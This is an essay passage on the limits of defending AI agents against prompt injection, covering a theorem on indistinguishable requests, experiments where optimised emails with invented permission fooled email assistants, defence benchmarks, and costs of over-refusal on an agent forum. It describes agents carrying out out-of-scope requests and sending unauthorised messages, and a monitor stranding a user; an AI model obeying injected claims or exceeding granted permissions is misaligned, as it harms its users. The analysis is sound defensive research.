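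Suppose the refund request can arrive in two situations. In *w⁺*, the head of department approved the refund, so paying is right. In *w⁻*, an attacker invented the approval, so paying is wrong. Let *O(w)* be everything the agent has available when it decides, including the email, its memory, its tools' output and the results of any checks. Only some of this information is verified.

The theorem applies when two conditions hold:

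1. An attacker can produce the unverified part of *O(w⁻)* by changing only inputs under their control, and the verified part does not rule it out.
2. *O(w⁺) = O(w⁻)*, so the two situations look identical to the agent.

Let *π(O, a)* be the probability that the agent takes action *a* after observing *O*. Because the observations are the same, this probability is the same number *p* in both situations. The chance of obeying the attack is *p*, and the chance of refusing the honest request is 1 − *p*. Therefore

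*π(O(w⁻), a) + [1 − π(O(w⁺), a)] = p + (1 − p) = 1*

At least one of the two error rates must be 50% or higher. An agent that always responds the same way to the same observation has a *p* of 0 or 1, so it makes one of the errors every time.

If *p* = 0.3, the agent pays the attacker 30% of the time and refuses the honest employee 70% of the time. A more cautious agent with *p* = 0.1 would pay the attacker 10% of the time but refuse the employee 90% of the time. Better training or a different system prompt can change *p*, but the two error rates still add up to 100%. The proof does not depend on language models, so a human clerk who had the same email and no way to check it would face the same choice.

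Now suppose the company requires the head of department to sign each approval, including the exact amount, with a key that the attacker does not have. Only the honest request arrives with a valid signature, so the agent can tell the two apart. It can avoid both errors by paying every request with a valid signature and refusing the rest.

However, there may still be honest and false requests that the agent cannot tell apart. If the head approved a refund over the phone but forgot to sign, the agent will refuse the honest request as it would a false claim. This is a smaller problem, because the employee can ask for the signature and try again. The company now has some delay instead of wrong payments and wrong refusals.

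### What the theorem does not prove

The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the conditions. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that they have not proved that such pairs exist in every deployment, and they do not estimate how common the pairs are. The theorem also takes the norm as given, so it cannot establish which actions are appropriate.

A corollary states that if every available verification method leaves at least one such pair, then no choice of method avoids the trade-off. The reason given for expecting every method to leave one is that attackers can invent an endless range of contexts, and each method checks only some of them. This argument is plausible but informal, and it is not a proof. *The Prompt Injection Impossibility* (2026), a blog post for users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, goes too far in presenting the argument as a formal proof that nobody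 can fully solve prompt injection. Its practical advice, to use several independent layers of defence, is sound either way.

How much the trade-off matters also depends on how many of the identical-looking requests are attacks, because the theorem adds error rates rather than numbers of errors. Suppose 1,000 such refund requests include 10 false ones. With *p* = 0.3, the agent pays 3 of the 10 false requests and refuses 693 of the 990 honest ones, making 696 errors. If it paid all 1,000, it would make only 10.

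The two errors may also differ in cost. Let *q* be the share of requests that are false, *L* the loss from paying a false one and *B* the loss from refusing an honest one. The expected cost per request is

*cost = q · p · L + (1 − q) · (1 − p) · B*

This is lowest at *p* = 1 when *qL* is less than (1 − *q*)*B*, and at *p* = 0 when *qL* is greater. If 1% of requests are false, the company should pay every request unless a false payment costs more than 99 times as much as a wrong refusal. But attackers would notice a company that always pays. If half of the requests became false, paying would make sense only if a false payment cost less than a wrong refusal. The theorem is therefore compatible with either a mild or a severe trade-off.

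*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves a separate impossibility theorem about software that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. The paper treats prompts as points in a connected space and gives each one a danger score, with scores below a threshold counting as safe. It shows that no rewriting method can treat similar prompts similarly, leave every safe prompt unchanged, and also make every output safe. A method that meets the first two conditions must also leave unchanged some borderline prompts, which score exactly at the threshold and so don't count as safe. Proving that clearly unsafe prompts get through as well requires a further assumption about how steeply the danger score rises near the edge of the safe region.

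Their theorem does not cover filters that block messages outright, changes to a model's training or architecture, or human review, which together make up most of the defences available to a forum. It also assumes that the prompt alone determines the danger, whereas Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian are concerned with messages whose danger depends on facts outside the text.

### The conditions on an open forum

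The company could deal with its refund problem because the employee, the head of department and the agent all belong to one organisation, which can decide whose signature counts. Strangers on Moltbook share no such authority. Moltbook's checks on accounts do not help a reader decide whether a post is true.

An attacker can easily meet the first condition there. A post saying that a skill is safe and that many owners use it reads the same whether or not it is true. Because accounts are easy to create and votes are easy to manipulate, an attacker can often fake a good reputation too. But the theorem allows for limits on the attacker's budget, so anything that increases the resources needed to fake a good record will reduce the number of pairs, even if it verifies none of the claims.

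The second condition is harder to meet than it may appear, because it covers everything the agent can find out before it acts. The weather skill that stole passwords had a description like the podcast skill's, but anyone who read its code could tell the difference. The remaining pairs involve claims that a reader can't test, such as a stranger's account of their own experience or a promise about what a service will do with data.

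A pair also needs an honest situation in which the agent should comply. If an owner never wants her agent to hand over a password at a stranger's request, refusing is right in both situations and she loses nothing. Many of the most dangerous requests on Moltbook are of this kind, so an agent can refuse them all without any trade-off. The difficulty arises when a stranger's post may legitimately change what the agent does, as with the podcast skill, and these are also the cases in which an open forum is most useful.

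The norm may be unclear. Contextual integrity relies on established practice, and a forum for agents that opened in January 2026 has had little time to establish any. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that reasonable people disagree about norms and that users delegate tasks in casual, ambiguous language. One owner might welcome a watering reminder that her agent picked up from a post, while another might be annoyed by it. Each owner can decide whether she wants such reminders, but few will have told their agents in advance.

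### Experiments with email assistants

Agents readily accept false claims of permission, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian showed with an automated attacker that revised emails for an assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attacker had up to 45 attempts for each scenario, but its first attempt worked in 61.4% of cases. The table compares its best emails with unoptimised ones, for that assistant and for three other models that received the same emails unchanged.

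| Model | Unoptimised emails | Emails optimised against Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.67% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 49.7% | 92.6% |

Transfer between models matters for a forum because an attacker doesn't know which model each reader uses. Newer models have since replaced all four and may respond differently.

These results show that the assistants were easy to deceive, but not that they had no better option. The system prompt barred the assistants from asking the user before sending, which removed the simplest way to check a claim. The experiment also did not include users who really had given the permission claimed in the emails, so it cannot show how many honest requests a stricter assistant would have refused.

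In a variant, the attacker was supposed to argue only from the user's interests, without inventing permission. This rarely worked against Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded 79.0% of the time against GPT-5.2. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat that figure as illustrative, because the attacker often claimed permission anyway.

Another experiment, with no attacker, shows how additional information can help. In 300 scenarios covering email, code, project management and finance, a user allowed an agent to handle certain requests from a particular person. That person then asked for something outside the permission. The experiment compared cases where this was the person's first request with cases where it followed one to ten ordinary requests.

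| Model | Out-of-scope requests carried out, no history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

The agents carried out 91.6% to 95.0% of permitted requests without a history and 93.0% to 94.0% with one, so they did not become more reluctant in general. History reduced one error without increasing the other, which the theorem allows because the agent had more information. But strangers on a forum often have no history with each other, and a patient attacker can build one by behaving well at first. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that early exchanges could shape an agent's idea of what its user permits.

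Agents also confused permissions when a single email thread contained two requests, one permitted and one not. GPT-5.2 sent an unauthorised message to an outsider in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added one sentence saying that outside communication needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. The errors therefore came more from unclear instructions and poor judgement than from any fundamental limit.

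### When a trusted record settles the question

*PISmith* (2026) provides independent evidence of a trade-off in practice. It reports tests of seven defences against an automated attacker trained by reinforcement learning, with results averaged over 13 benchmarks. None of the defences both resisted the attacker and let agents do their normal work. The more robust ones resisted it by blocking harmless content along with the attacks. This fits Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument, but it does not show that the trade-off was unavoidable, because the defences may have missed differences between attacks and harmless content that a better defence would have used.

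One way to find out whether security and openness must trade off is to test agents on cases where the necessary information is available. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) cites Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's point that an agent may be unable to verify context when it has to decide. In each of the paper's 90 cases, the user therefore names the source that settles the decision. In one case, a buyer claims a refund of $1,074.99 for a damaged item, but the user has told the agent to follow the order record, which allows $899.99. The agent can tell an inflated claim from an honest one by comparing it with the record.

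They tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5, and averaged the results.

| Defence | Attack success | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool result | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| DRIFT's tool for removing injections | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| ARGUS, which checks the evidence for each action | 9.8% | 78.9% |
| Progent | 15.4% | 74.9% |
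| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Two of the defences reduced attacks and slightly increased the share of harmless tasks completed, so security and usefulness did not conflict for them. CaMeL showed an extreme trade-off between the two, caused by its strict rules rather than a lack of information. The attacks were written in advance and not adapted to each defence, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

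Against DRIFT's tool, 2.4% of attacks that tried to give the agent a new objective succeeded, compared with 12.1% of those that made a false statement about the current facts. This supports Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's view that screening text for instructions misses attacks that work through context.

Zhang, Bertran and colleagues define an injection as content meant to influence a decision that its source has no right to determine. If a source makes a false claim about something it does have the right to determine, they call this misinformation. For example, if an agent's task is only to record a buyer's reason for a return, a buyer who lies about the reason is giving misinformation.

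An owner could apply this to a forum by telling her agent not to let any post determine what it installs, buys or sends. This rule would settle many cases in advance, but it would not protect the agent from false reports about which skills work, and it would stop the agent from adopting a good skill without her help.

### What each way out gives up

Verifying more claims removes pairs, as the signed refund approval did, but someone has to run the checks and everyone has to trust them. Honest people who lack the right credentials then have trouble getting their requests accepted, so forums would become safer partly by becoming less open.

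Agents also have to preserve a claim's verification status when they pass it on. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) studies cases where one agent hands a claim to another and drops the note that nobody has verified it. In a controlled test, it keeps the claim and the proposed action the same and removes only that note, to measure how the loss changes the decisions of a model that monitors the second agent. This kind of failure can occur without an attacker adding anything.

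Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, describe a related problem between companies. An agent might attach a score to a request to show how confident it is that the user wants the request made. The receiving company can't check the score without the conversation behind it, and sending that conversation would reveal private information. They argue that trusting the score unchecked is worse than having no score, but they offer this as a conjecture, without experiments.

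**Asking the owner** reduces the agent's autonomy, whereas Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's claim is about fully autonomous agents. Asking works best when the question is about the owner's own wishes, which she knows best. If a post says that a service deletes all data after a day, she may know no more than her agent does. Asking can also cause approval fatigue, and Bhatia and Neuman point out that a system designed only to avoid the agent's errors can produce human errors in this way.

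Refusing only high-stakes actions limits the damage from mistakes. Bhatia and Neuman recommend basing an agent's caution mainly on how easily the action can be reversed. An agent could then save a note on a stranger's word but would need proof before sending money. But the owner loses help with important tasks, which may be the ones she most wants to delegate. Small errors can also accumulate in the agent's memory.

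Refusal can also harm the user. In Bhatia and Neuman's main example, an assistant pays a deposit to reserve a flat. The letting agency's agent then demands the tenant's full bank history and biometric identification, which is more than the tenant has agreed to share. A security monitor correctly stops the process, and the tenant loses both the deposit and the flat. A person might have negotiated, or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy.

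They suggest attaching a recovery step to the original permission, so the system can undo or offset what the agent has done. On a forum, recovery would require the cooperation of a stranger who may already have the money. They also hypothesise that easy, reliable recovery could make developers less careful about the checks that come before an action.

An agent cannot keep both error rates small within a pair, but if pairs are rare, it can reasonably accept a small overall error rate, as most shops do with fraud. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 requests are impossible to verify and the agent judges the other 980 correctly. If it refuses all 20, it obeys no attacks and loses at most 2% of requests. But if most useful posts on a forum are impossible to verify, the same policy would make the forum nearly worthless.

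A low attack success rate is also less reassuring on a large forum, where many agents can read the same post. A post that succeeded as rarely as the unoptimised emails did against Sonnet 4.6 would still work on about 67 of 10,000 agents.
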